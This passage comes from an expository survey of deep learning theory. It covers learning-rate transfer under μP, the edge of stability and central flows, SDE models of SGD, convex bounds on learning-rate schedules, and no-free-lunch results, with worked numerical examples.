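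Even if the limit were the right one, the best learning rate might approach its limiting value too slowly to be of use. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, work out how quickly it has to settle, using three quantities:

- a, the difference between the best loss at width n and the best loss at infinite width;
- b, the difference between the best setting at width n and the best setting at infinite width;
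- c, the extra loss that an infinitely wide network suffers if it uses the best setting for width n.

Near its minimum, the curve of loss against learning rate is roughly a parabola, so c is proportional to b². If the curve at width n is within about a of the limiting curve everywhere, its minimum is at a learning rate where the limiting curve is at most about 2a above its own minimum. Convergence alone therefore ensures that c is at most about as large as a, and b at most about as large as √a. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if c shrinks faster than a. When a falls as n^−α and b as n^−β, this happens exactly when β > α/2.

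Suppose the loss gap a is 1/n. If b is also 1/n, then at a width of 1,000 the loss gap is 0.001 and the penalty for copying the setting is about a millionth. If b is 1/√n, the penalty is about 0.001, as large as the loss gap. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in this second case, tuning a small network gives no better scaling of performance with compute than tuning the large one directly. With one setting to tune and training compute proportional to n², a hundred times more compute reduces the remaining loss gap by a factor of 6.3 with either method. If b were 1/n, transfer would reduce it by a factor of 10.

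### What theorists have proved about transfer

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges at all under μP. It covers linear networks of any depth, trained on all the examples at once with squared loss. In the infinite-width limit, the network's output after one step is proportional to the learning rate. With a single training example whose inputs have a mean square of 1, the output is the correct answer multiplied by the learning rate and by the number of trained layers, L, so the best rate is 1/L. At width n, the best rate differs from its limit by at most about 1/√n. By the criterion of Ghosh and colleagues, a gap of exactly that size would count as fast only if the loss gap shrank more slowly than 1/n.

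For later steps, Hayou proves convergence but gives no rate, and assumes that the limiting loss has a single lowest point. In his experiments with nonlinear networks and Adam, which the theorem doesn't cover, the range of nearly optimal learning rates widened as training went on. When the range is that wide, developers only need the right order of magnitude, so slow convergence does little harm.

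Ghosh and colleagues found both fast and slow cases. In the fast case, they tune the penalty on large weights in a model with fixed random features. For width n and inputs of d numbers, the loss gap and the gap in the best penalty both shrink at least as fast as d/n, and the extra loss from copying the penalty shrinks at least as fast as (d/n)². These bounds depend on the ratio of width to input size, so a width of 10,000 is large for inputs of 100 numbers but not for small color photographs, which have about 3,000.

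The slow case is a two-layer ReLU network that learns, under μP, whether a point in 64 dimensions lies outside a sphere. The best learning rate kept drifting upward with width, and its estimated rate of convergence was no better than the one that holds automatically. The suspected reason is that a two-layer network needs very many units to represent the sphere accurately. In another task, the best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, which tuning only narrower networks would not have revealed.

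In a small language model trained with Adam, by contrast, the best learning rate at width 128 was nearly optimal at every width up to 2,048, although the loss improved slowly with width n, with a gap that shrank roughly as n^−0.52. Ghosh and colleagues split each training step into the few directions that reduce the loss most and all the rest. The leading directions accounted for most of the improvement and behaved almost identically at every width. The contribution of the others improved with width but depended little on the learning rate. With Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads its updates over many directions, this separation was weaker, and the best learning rate at width 128 was noticeably suboptimal for the wider models.

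This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is qualitative. Nobody can train an infinitely wide language model, so the model of width 2,048 served as a proxy. There is also little theory for the case that matters most in practice, in which width and training length grow together. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) studies this case in linear networks with few layers and describes theoretical understanding of it as limited.

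### How wide is wide enough?

Apart from learning rates, one can ask whether networks of different widths behave alike in general. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks of increasing width under μP and compared their losses, their predictions on individual examples and their internal features. The width at which the loss curves became nearly identical depended on the task:

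| Task | Length of training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | one pass | about 128 |
| ImageNet | four passes | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (text from Wikipedia) | one pass | about 4,000 |

Developers use networks of all these widths, so this result supports using the feature-learning limit to describe practical networks. But on the two harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones only early in training and then fell behind, so the width needed to keep up grew with the length of training. A table like this one therefore can't establish that the limit describes a model trained on a thousand times more text.

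Some of the difference between widths comes from the random initial weights, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes that part. When Vyas and colleagues did this, the averaged narrow networks still did worse than a single wide network. Being narrow therefore changes what a typical network learns, as well as making it more random. The agreement between widths also weakened when they reused the same training data many times, because the training loss kept changing with width up to the widest networks they tried, although the test results converged.

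Networks of successive widths can agree closely and still be far from the infinite-width limit if the error falls as slowly as 1/ln(n), where n is the width. Ruling this out requires measuring how the differences between networks shrink over a wide range of widths.

### Is μP the reason that transfer works?

Yang and colleagues argued that μP should be the only parameterization that allows transfer across widths. Everett and colleagues tested this by training tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion weights, using four parameterizations and three optimizers. Learning rates transferred under all four once each type of layer had its own scaling rule. The best combination with Adam did better than μP. It kept the default initial weights, held the input layer's learning rate constant and let the other rates fall as 1/n. Hayou also proves that transfer fails under the default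 rules, but his version of those rules uses one constant learning rate for every layer, so the two results are compatible.

The theory allowed for this result because its scaling rules depend on an assumption about how strongly the updates align with the inputs. Adam's learning rate for the hidden layers should fall with width n as 1/n if they align fully, and as 1/√n if they don't align at all. For a network 16 times wider, that means dividing the learning rate by 16 or by 4, respectively. Everett and colleagues found that the best-performing rules were often ones that earlier theory had excluded.

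They also found a problem with Adam that is unrelated to alignment. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. Under the mean-field parameterization, hidden-layer gradients shrink as n^−1.5, so they become 1,000 times smaller when the width grows from 100 to 10,000. Eventually the constant is much larger than the gradients, and the updates become too small. Some of these parameterizations are equivalent in theory, but they performed alike only after this problem was fixed.

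Kosson and colleagues measured the alignment during training. They use the identity

relative change in a layer's output = alignment ratio × relative change in its weights

where the alignment ratio is how well the update lines up with the inputs, divided by how well the weights do. μP assumes that this ratio grows as √n, which would make it about 45 at a width of 2,048. In their language models, it began at a value that depended on width but soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide and narrow networks need the same relative weight changes, and μP makes them too small in the wide ones.

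Batch size is a large part of the reason. A training step changes the output for a given token through that token's own gradient and those of the other tokens in the batch. If the gradients are unrelated, each other token's effect is about √n times weaker than the token's own, where n is the network's width. In a batch of B tokens, these effects add up randomly to about √(B/n) times the token's own contribution. The theory requires B/n to be small, but for a million tokens and a width of 2,048 it is about 500, which makes the combined effect of the other tokens about 23 times the token's own. Early in training, the gradients of different tokens resemble each other, which is why μP's assumption holds at first.

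Transfer still works because of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. With AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use, this shrinking eventually balances the growth from training, and the relative change per step then depends only on √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. For a model 16 times wider, μP divides η by 16. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred poorly in long runs when λ stayed the same, which eventually makes the relative changes four times smaller. Learning rates transferred well with independent weight decay, which makes λ 16 times larger and so eventually cancels μP's scaling, leaving the relative changes the same as in the small model.

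The remaining effect of μP is to make the first steps smaller in wide models, much like warmup, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it. To check this, Kosson and colleagues removed μP's scaling and added a stronger warmup in which the learning rate grew exponentially. This also gave good transfer, although it could need tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Ordinary linear warmup was not enough, even when it lasted for half of training.

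The earlier *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) only partly fits this account. With standard weight decay, the best learning rate did not transfer from the smallest model to larger ones. It also failed to transfer with one fixed strength of independent decay, possibly because the larger models were unstable, but the best combination of learning rate and decay did seem to transfer. The recipe is therefore valid over a wide range, but it includes the optimizer, the weight decay and the batch size, none of which is specified by taking the width to infinity.

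### When the answer depends on the order

Theorists also take depth to infinity, usually in residual networks, where each layer adds its output to a running total. To keep this total from exploding, they have to shrink each layer's contribution, which they can do in more than one way. If there are 100 layers with random contributions of size about 1, multiplying each by 1/√100 gives a total of about 1, while multiplying each by 1/100 gives about 0.1. With the first scaling, the total varies randomly from layer to layer even in the limit, while with the second, the randomness disappears and the total changes smoothly with depth. According to Simon and colleagues, the two scalings lead to qualitatively different solutions in realistic transformers (the architecture of most language models), and it isn't yet clear which limit matters more. There is therefore no single infinite-depth limit that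 a real network could be close to.

The order in which two quantities go to infinity can also matter. Some pairs of limits give the same result in either order if the parameterization is sensible. For other pairs, such as depth and width in non-residual networks, the result depends on the order and on the ratio between the two quantities as they grow.

Data and model size are the most important such pair, and a standard calculation with random data shows why. If each of P examples consists of N independent random numbers with variance 1, the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix all equal 1. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix approach 1 if N stays fixed while P goes to infinity. But if both grow with N/P fixed at 0.25, the sample eigenvalues spread out between 0.25 and 2.25, and they stay spread out however large N and P become. In a linear model, these eigenvalues determine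 how quickly training learns each direction in the data, so the ratio N/P affects training even when both numbers are very large.

In the theorems behind μP, width goes to infinity first, but language models have far more training tokens than units. The example from Kosson and colleagues has about ten million tokens per unit of width. If developers increase the data in proportion to the number of weights, which grows as n² for width n at fixed depth, doubling the width also doubles the tokens per unit. By that measure, larger models are further from the conditions of the theorems. But the number of tokens per weight stays the same, and nobody has established which ratio controls the error. Simon and colleagues think a theory of transfer will probably need a joint limit in which width and data grow together.

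### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, by analogy with how engineers solve equations for heat or airflow on a grid. A finer grid reduces the error but takes more computation. If the hypothesis holds, increasing a network's width and depth would likewise bring it closer to the infinite network, at the expense of more computation.

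The analogy also shows what the hypothesis leaves out. In the simplest method for computing how heat spreads, the time step must be no larger than half the square of the grid spacing, in suitable units. The largest allowed step is 0.005 for a spacing of 0.1, and 0.00125 for a spacing of 0.05. Halving the spacing but keeping the time step at 0.005 makes the computed temperatures blow up, much as widening a network without adjusting the learning rates makes its outputs blow up. Numerical analysts have proved which refinements work and how quickly the error falls. For neural networks, μP provides part of the answer to which refinements work, but there is no comparable result for how quickly the error falls, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

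They hold that finite size typically makes a network perform worse and is worth accepting only because it saves data, time, memory and computation. They say the hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that one could not get in any other way. The results of Vyas and colleagues on fresh data support the hypothesis, since wider networks did better. With repeated data, wider networks sometimes did worse, but this probably does not refute it, because stopping the training earlier or adding weight decay might help a wide network just as much as reducing its width. The hypothesis is hard to refute because a critic would have to rule out every alternative way of getting the same benefit.

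The claim that these limits describe finite networks would be much easier to test if it named a quantity and a rate of convergence, because the same network can be close to its infinite limit in one respect and far from it in another. For the small language model of Ghosh and colleagues, the loss gap shrank with width n as n^−0.52, so halving it takes a network almost four times as wide, with about 14 times as many weights in its hidden layers. The best learning rate, however, had already settled at a width of 128.

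## Do guarantees for gradient descent survive realistic step sizes and noise?

The kernel theory of wide networks usually assumes infinitely small training steps. Optimization theory has guarantees for the finite steps used in practice. The best known is the descent lemma, which gives a maximum learning rate below which every step reduces the loss. In ordinary networks, practical learning rates soon exceed this maximum during training, yet the loss still falls in the long run.

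### The descent lemma

Let g be the gradient of the loss L at the weights w, and let η be the learning rate, so that one step moves the weights to w − ηg. Let S be the highest sharpness anywhere on the straight line between the old and new weights. Taylor's theorem then gives

L(w − ηg) ≤ L(w) − η|g|² + ½η²S|g|² = L(w) − η(1 − ηS/2)|g|²

The loss therefore falls whenever S is below 2/η, or equivalently, whenever the control parameter ηS/2 is below 1. If this holds for T steps, adding up the inequalities shows that the squared gradient norm was at most (L(w₀) − L_min) / (Tη(1 − ηS/2)) at some step. Many convergence proofs for gradient descent use this argument.

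On a quadratic loss ½ax², each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηa. With a learning rate η of 0.1, gradient descent diverges if the curvature a exceeds 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the error by −0.9, and 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps. At a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and the error grows 117-fold in 50 steps. On a quadratic in many dimensions, gradient descent diverges if the curvature exceeds the threshold in even one direction.

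### Training at the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during full-batch training, in which every step uses the entire training set. In one experiment, they trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. The sharpness rose to this value, and the weights then began to oscillate more and more widely along the steepest direction, as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked. The loss would have kept growing on a quadratic, but here it soon began to fall again, with many small reversals, while the sharpness stayed at about 200.

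Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. They found it in eleven architectures trained on the same images and in a transformer trained on text. When they lowered the learning rate partway through training, raising the threshold from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new threshold. The usual form of momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. This changes the threshold for a quadratic to (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness leveled off there instead. Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability alongside scaling laws among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

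A very small learning rate would satisfy the lemma's condition throughout training, but it is often impractical. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness would rise from 6.3 to about 2,228 if the steps were infinitely small. To satisfy the condition throughout, the learning rate would therefore have to be less than 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

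The lemma is still true, but it implies nothing about most of that run. Its control parameter, ηS/2, also differs from the ones in physics because continued training pushes it towards 1, whereas a spacecraft does not approach the speed of light just by continuing its journey. Checking the condition at the start is enough only if the sharpness hardly changes, as in the lazy regime. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness rose less in wider networks, as one would expect from the kernel theory, and less on easier tasks.

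Practical advice based on the lemma also did badly. The guaranteed decrease in the loss is largest at η = 1/S, which suggests resetting the learning rate to this value at every step. This rule reduced the loss every time, but it did clearly worse than a learning rate fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often made the loss rise.

### Why the oscillations do not blow up

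A quadratic diverges because its curvature is the same everywhere. In a network the curvature changes as the weights move, and two variables are enough to show why this helps:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − ½y

Here y is the curvature in the x direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1y and adds 0.05(1 − x²) to y. While x is close to zero, y rises by about 0.05 per step. Once y passes 20, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When |x| exceeds 1, y starts to fall, and when y drops below 20, the oscillation shrinks.

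The same thing happens with a general loss. An oscillation of size x along the steepest direction adds a term ½x²∇S to the gradient, where ∇S points in the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. This term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. Because of it, each gradient descent step also moves slightly towards lower sharpness.

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) worked out this mechanism for a single unstable direction. It proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent follows nearly the same path as a version constrained to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously analyzes one simple function and explains why its final sharpness is just below the threshold. Theorists were still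 looking for more general proofs in 2026. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites a convergence proof from the same year that relies on a property called product-stability. These results don't explain why a network's sharpness rises in the first place.

### Predicting the average path

In most networks several directions eventually oscillate at once, and their interactions are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore predict only the average path. An oscillation x averages to zero but x² does not, so averaging the gradient leaves one extra term:

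dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here σ² is the variance of the oscillation, and the equation is called the central flow. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, the requirement that it stay there determines σ², because only one value makes the oscillations push the sharpness down as fast as it would otherwise rise. In the example with x and y, that value is 1. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as ordinary gradient flow.

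The central flow equation has no constants to fit, so an experiment can show that it is wrong. Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and its central flow from the same initial weights on six architectures, including a ResNet, a vision transformer and a small sequence transformer. The central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent's path, while gradient flow moved away from it once training reached the edge of stability. The central flow also predicted how strongly the weights oscillated along each unstable direction and how much this raised the average loss, which is σ²/η for a single direction. They prove that the loss along the central flow never increases, so the spikes in a real loss curve come from the oscillations around it.

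The central flow matched gradient descent less closely at higher learning rates, and the match was often poor for networks with ReLU or other activation functions that have kinks. It was also usually worse with cross-entropy than with squared error. At very high learning rates, gradient descent sometimes diverged in the middle of training, but the central flow never did, because its derivation requires the sharpness to stay at the threshold. That requirement is taken from experiments, so the central flow can't be used to predict this failure or to guarantee that training will be stable. It also takes a lot of computation, so the experiments used only small networks and datasets.

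Their theory also covers RMSProp, an adaptive optimizer that divides each weight's learning rate by the recent typical size of its gradient. For RMSProp, the threshold is 2 and applies to the effective sharpness, which accounts for these different step sizes. The oscillations reduce the effective sharpness in two ways, by moving the weights to flatter regions and by making the gradients larger, which shortens the steps. The central flow predicted RMSProp's path slightly less accurately than gradient descent's. When Cohen and colleagues removed the term that lowers the curvature, the flow moved into steeper regions, took smaller steps there and reduced the loss more slowly. The oscillations therefore help RMSProp train faster by keeping the curvature low.

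Adam is RMSProp with momentum, and the central flows do not yet include momentum. Researchers have observed an adaptive version of the edge of stability in Adam, but they do not have an equally accurate prediction of Adam's path.

### What changes with mini-batches?

Developers usually train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of the training set at each step, so the curvature varies from step to step. Suppose that the learning rate is 0.1 and that, in some direction, half the batches have a curvature of 0 and the other half have a curvature of 30. The average curvature is 15, which is below the threshold of 20. But a step on a batch with zero curvature leaves the error unchanged, while a step on any other batch multiplies it by −2, so the error doubles in size about every two steps.

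SGD should therefore need a lower sharpness than full-batch training, especially with small batches, whose curvature varies more. In the 2021 study, Cohen and colleagues found that smaller batches led to lower sharpness, as expected, but the sharpness did not always settle at a fixed value, let alone one they could calculate from the learning rate and batch size.

Andreyev and Beneventano proposed in 2024 that a different quantity, the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, settles near 2/η. There is no central flow for SGD yet. Cohen and colleagues are not sure that SGD oscillates around a definite path, although an equation might still predict its loss curve.

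### Treating batch noise as continuous

Another approach describes the randomness of SGD with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), that is, a differential equation with a random term:

dX = −∇L(X) dt + √(ηΣ(X)) dW

X stands for the weights and W for Brownian motion, a random walk with infinitely small steps. Σ is the covariance of the noise in the batch gradients, and one training step takes time η.

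The most useful consequence of this model is the linear scaling rule: if we multiply the batch size by κ, we should also multiply the learning rate by κ. Suppose the gradient hardly changes over κ steps. At the old settings, these steps move the weights by κηg on average, with a total noise variance of κη²Σ. At the new settings, a single step also moves the weights by κηg on average. Its gradient noise has variance Σ/κ, which the larger learning rate multiplies by κ²η², again giving κη²Σ. One large step can therefore replace κ small ones, and the computations for the larger batch can run on many processors at once. In 2017, Priya Goyal and colleagues used the rule to train an ImageNet classifier in an hour.

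For a quadratic with constant noise, the error of the SDE has an exact formula. SGD and the SDE both end up fluctuating around the minimum, and their variances are related by

variance under SGD / variance under the SDE = 1 / (1 − ηa/2)

where a is the curvature. At a learning rate of 0.1 this gives:

| Curvature | ηa/2 | Variance under SGD relative to the SDE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
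| 2 | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 20 |

The accuracy of the SDE depends on the same parameter as the descent lemma. The SDE is accurate in directions far from the edge of stability. It fails at the edge, where the variance under SGD becomes infinite, because the SDE remains stable at any learning rate. It also fails without noise, because it then becomes gradient flow, which does not describe full-batch training at the edge of stability.

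### Testing the SDE

*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that the SDE approximates SGD in distribution when the learning rate is small. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, object that such proofs require an unrealistically small learning rate and do not specify how small. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) adds that the noise disappears as the learning rate goes to zero. The proven approximation is therefore most accurate when the SDE barely differs from gradient flow.

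Li and colleagues test the SDE at ordinary learning rates. Simulating it directly would require a full-batch gradient at each of many tiny steps, so their method, SVAG (stochastic variance amplified gradient), uses only ordinary batches. It divides the learning rate by a number l and combines the gradients from two batches with the weights (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2.

For l = 5, these weights are 2 and −1, which add up to 1, so the average gradient stays the same, but the variance is 2² + (−1)² = 5 times as large. Five such steps, each a fifth as long, produce the same average movement and variance as one step of SGD. At l = 1 the method is SGD. Li and colleagues prove that the difference between SVAG and the SDE shrinks at least as fast as 1/l. The proof requires a smooth loss, which ReLU networks do not have. If the results change as l increases, the SDE is a bad model of SGD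 for that network. In the quadratic example with a curvature of 10, raising l from 1 to 5 would reduce the variance from 2 times the SDE's value to 1.11 times, so the test would detect the failure.

For image classifiers trained with standard settings, test accuracy did not change as l increased. Li and colleagues also replaced the batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was again about 89%. These results are fairly good evidence that the SDE can predict test accuracy in these settings, but weaker evidence about the path of the weights, since quite different weights can have the same accuracy.

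*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization* argues instead that SGD generalizes well because its steps are finite, not because of the noise in an SDE. It compares SGD with a variant that takes several smaller steps on each batch. Both have the same SDE as the learning rate goes to zero, but they differ at finite learning rates. The SVAG results count against this view for the networks that Li and colleagues tested, because SVAG removes the effect of finite steps and keeps the noise.

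Other evidence is mixed. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) reports that a simulated SDE follows SGD's training loss, test loss and feature sparsity. But the match is only qualitative, and it depends on a noise constant fitted to the SGD run in each setting. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) cites a direct comparison designed to detect deviations when the learning rate is large relative to the batch size.

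### When the noise is too weak

Li and colleagues also derive a condition that must hold if the SDE is accurate. It applies to networks with normalization layers, in which multiplying the weights by a constant does not change the output. The loss is then constant along the direction of the weight vector, so every gradient is at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step lengthens them, adding on average η²(G + N) to their squared length. G is the squared length of the average gradient and N is the total variance of the batch noise. Weight decay of strength λ meanwhile reduces the squared length by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step. In equilibrium the two effects balance:

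| Model | Squared length of the weights |
|---|---|
| SGD | η(G + N) / 2λ |
| SDE | ηN / 2λ |

The SDE has no G term because infinitely small steps along the average gradient turn the weight vector without lengthening it. The two lengths can be close only if G is small compared with N, meaning that noise dominates the gradient.

This also explains why the linear scaling rule fails for very large batches. The rule can work only if the weights have the same length at every batch size, but multiplying the batch size by κ divides N by κ and leaves G unchanged. If G is 1% of N at a batch size of 128, then by the formula above the squared length of the weights would be 9% greater at a batch size of 1,280 and almost twice as great at 12,800. Li and colleagues therefore propose using a single run with small batches to estimate the largest batch size for which the rule can work.

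This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the SDE may approximate SGD poorly even when noise dominates the gradient. The success of the linear scaling rule does not prove that the SDE is accurate either. Li and colleagues construct an example in which the rule works at every learning rate and batch size, although SGD never comes close to its SDE.

For Adam, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) instead uses a square-root rule, which doubles the learning rate when the batch size quadruples. If noise dominates, quadrupling the batch size halves the typical gradient size that Adam divides by. This already doubles the average movement per step, so doubling the learning rate makes it four times as large. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns against deriving or using SDEs naively, because some SDE models of an optimizer are more realistic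 than others.

The SDE remains popular with theorists. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) extends it to changing learning rates by measuring time as the sum of the learning rates so far. The noise strength at any time is then the current learning rate divided by the batch size, so lowering the learning rate near the end of training, as developers usually do, also reduces the noise.

### A convex theory of a non-convex problem

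A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Neural network losses are not convex. Even so, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found that a bound for convex functions reproduces much of what happens when developers change the learning rate while training language models.

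The bound limits the expected loss at the last step of SGD. It depends on the schedule of learning rates, the number of steps T, the distance D from the initial weights to a reference point such as the nearest minimum, and an upper limit G on the typical size of the gradients (no longer the G of the previous calculation). Unlike the descent lemma, it sets no limit on sharpness, so training at the edge of stability does not violate its conditions. At the best learning rate, the bound is DG/√T times a factor that depends on the schedule. For 50,000 steps, the general formula gives:

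| Schedule | Factor in the bound | Best initial learning rate, in units of D/(G√T) |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| constant, then falling linearly to zero over the last 20% | 2.2 | 0.51 |
| falling linearly to zero throughout | 2.0 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement comes from the cooldown, the final decrease in the learning rate. With a constant learning rate, the factor grows with the logarithm of T, and the cooldown removes this growth.

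Schaipp and colleagues compared the bound with the loss curves of a 210-million-weight language model. Both drop suddenly when the cooldown begins. The bound also implies that the best learning rate falls as 1/√T. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate smoothly from the start, and the bound implies that its best learning rate is about twice that of a constant schedule with a cooldown. Earlier experiments had found both of these learning-rate patterns.

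They then used the bound to make new predictions. According to the table, a linear schedule, which lowers the learning rate throughout training, needs about twice the initial learning rate of a schedule with a 20% cooldown. They trained a model with 124 million weights at many combinations of learning rate and cooldown length, and the best learning rates followed the predicted curve almost exactly. The linear schedule reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown.

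In another test, they extended training from 50,000 steps to 100,000 and 200,000. Based on the bound, they multiplied the learning rate for the additional steps by 0.525 in the shorter run and 0.375 in the longer one. This lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate unchanged. The gain is small, but getting it by training longer would have taken about 6–7% more steps.

### What does the agreement justify?

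These results justify using the bound to choose a schedule for a similar run, because calculating it takes almost no compute and its predictions were correct. In the engineers' terms, the validation domain consists mainly of models with 124 and 210 million weights trained for up to 200,000 steps, though Schaipp and colleagues also report some experiments on images. A model with a hundred times as many weights is outside this domain.

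The bound matches only the shape of the loss curves, not their height. Nobody knows D and G for a real network, so Schaipp and colleagues set both to 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about these models, including whether a run will reach a particular loss. The theorem is also limited to SGD, whereas the language models were trained with AdamW, so it cannot account for differences between optimizers.

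The resemblance between the theoretical and real curves also depends on the choice of bound. The standard convex bound on the best loss so far is equally valid as the bound on the last step, but its curve looks nothing like the real ones. Somebody who had tried only the standard bound would have concluded that convex theory fails here. The resemblance is therefore weaker evidence than the predictions about learning rates, which Schaipp and colleagues checked with new runs.

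Another reason the sudden drop during the cooldown is weak evidence is that other theories also predict it. In the SDE for a quadratic with constant noise, the average loss stays above its minimum by an amount proportional to the learning rate, so lowering the rate lowers the loss. At the edge of stability, smaller steps reduce the oscillations across the steep directions. The drop therefore does not show that the loss is nearly convex in the region where training happens. A different theory is less likely to predict the same doubling of the learning rate by accident, because the doubling is a specific number.

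The agreement also does not justify other conclusions from convexity. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so if networks were convex in all relevant respects, training could not get trapped at a higher loss, whatever its starting point. None of these experiments tests whether training can get trapped this way.

Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why the convex theory works, but they find that its match with training depends on the gradients not shrinking to zero. They suggest that batch noise or kinks in the loss keep the gradients large. Another possible reason, from the analysis of central flows, is that most of the gradient at the edge of stability comes from oscillations. If the gradients in the formula shrink as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, the sudden drop almost disappears, and a constant rate with a cooldown does much better than a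 cosine schedule. Training runs in which the gradients shrink would therefore be a good test of the theory.

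## What must be assumed about the data?

Most of the conditions so far concern the network and its training, such as width, learning rate and batch size. These conditions alone cannot guarantee a low test error, because for every way of training a network, there are data on which the trained network does no better than guessing on new examples.

### No free lunch

Suppose the inputs are strings of three bits and each is labeled yes or no. There are 8 inputs and 256 ways to label them. A learner that has seen the labels of five inputs can rule out all but 8 of these labelings, one for each way to label the other three inputs. Each unseen input is labeled yes in four of the 8 labelings and no in the other four. Whether the learner follows a pattern in the labels it has seen or predicts the opposite, its error on the unseen inputs, averaged over the 8 labelings, is exactly 50%.

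In 1996 David Wolpert proved the general version, one of the no-free-lunch theorems. If every possible target counts equally, all learning algorithms have the same average error on inputs outside the training set. The equal weighting is the important premise because almost all labelings have no pattern. Of all the ways to label 1,000 images yes or no, fewer than one in a million can come from a program more than 20 bits shorter than the list of labels. The labels people care about are not typical of all possible labelings, so the theorem does not imply that all algorithms are equally good at recognizing photographs.

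An algorithm can beat guessing on unseen inputs only if the functions it favors suit the data. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call this preference the inductive bias and describe it, in Bayesian terms, as a prior over functions.

Compression bounds hold for any distribution of i.i.d. examples, but they don't contradict this argument. They are vacuous for random labels, and nearly all the labelings in Wolpert's average are effectively random. These bounds replace an assumption about the data with a check that one can make only after training, so anyone who wants a guarantee in advance still has to assume something about the data.

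### Why simple inputs or simple targets are not enough

Assumptions about the data can concern the inputs or the target, the function that gives the right output for each input. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) gives evidence that neither kind of assumption is enough alone, at least for training methods like those used in practice.

His first theorem fixes a target, a small network that adds up the outputs of some ReLU units and clips the sum to between 0 and 1. The number of units must grow with the input dimension d, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. The theorem covers algorithms whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs undergo the same invertible linear transformation. No efficient algorithm of this kind can learn the target for every input distribution, provided that a certain problem in logic is as hard as computer scientists believe.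 Gradient descent is of this kind if one first transforms the data so that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, a common preprocessing step. Some restriction on the algorithm is necessary, because a program that always returns the fixed target would succeed without any data.

The proof uses a linear transformation that can turn the weights of the fixed target into those of almost any other network of the same form. Learning a difficult target on some inputs is then equivalent to learning the fixed target on transformed inputs. An algorithm that could learn the fixed target on all inputs could therefore learn every such target on all inputs, which earlier work had shown to be hard. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) proves a similar result for algorithms of any kind, showing that under complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm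 provably succeeds for most weights and every input distribution.

Shamir's second theorem fixes simple inputs instead, such as Gaussian ones, and uses periodic targets. Suppose the target is cos(2πw\*·x) for an unknown list of weights w\*, and the model is cos(2πw·x). For standard Gaussian inputs, the part of the expected squared error that depends on the direction of w\* is

−exp(−2π²|w − w\*|²) − exp(−2π²|w + w\*|²)

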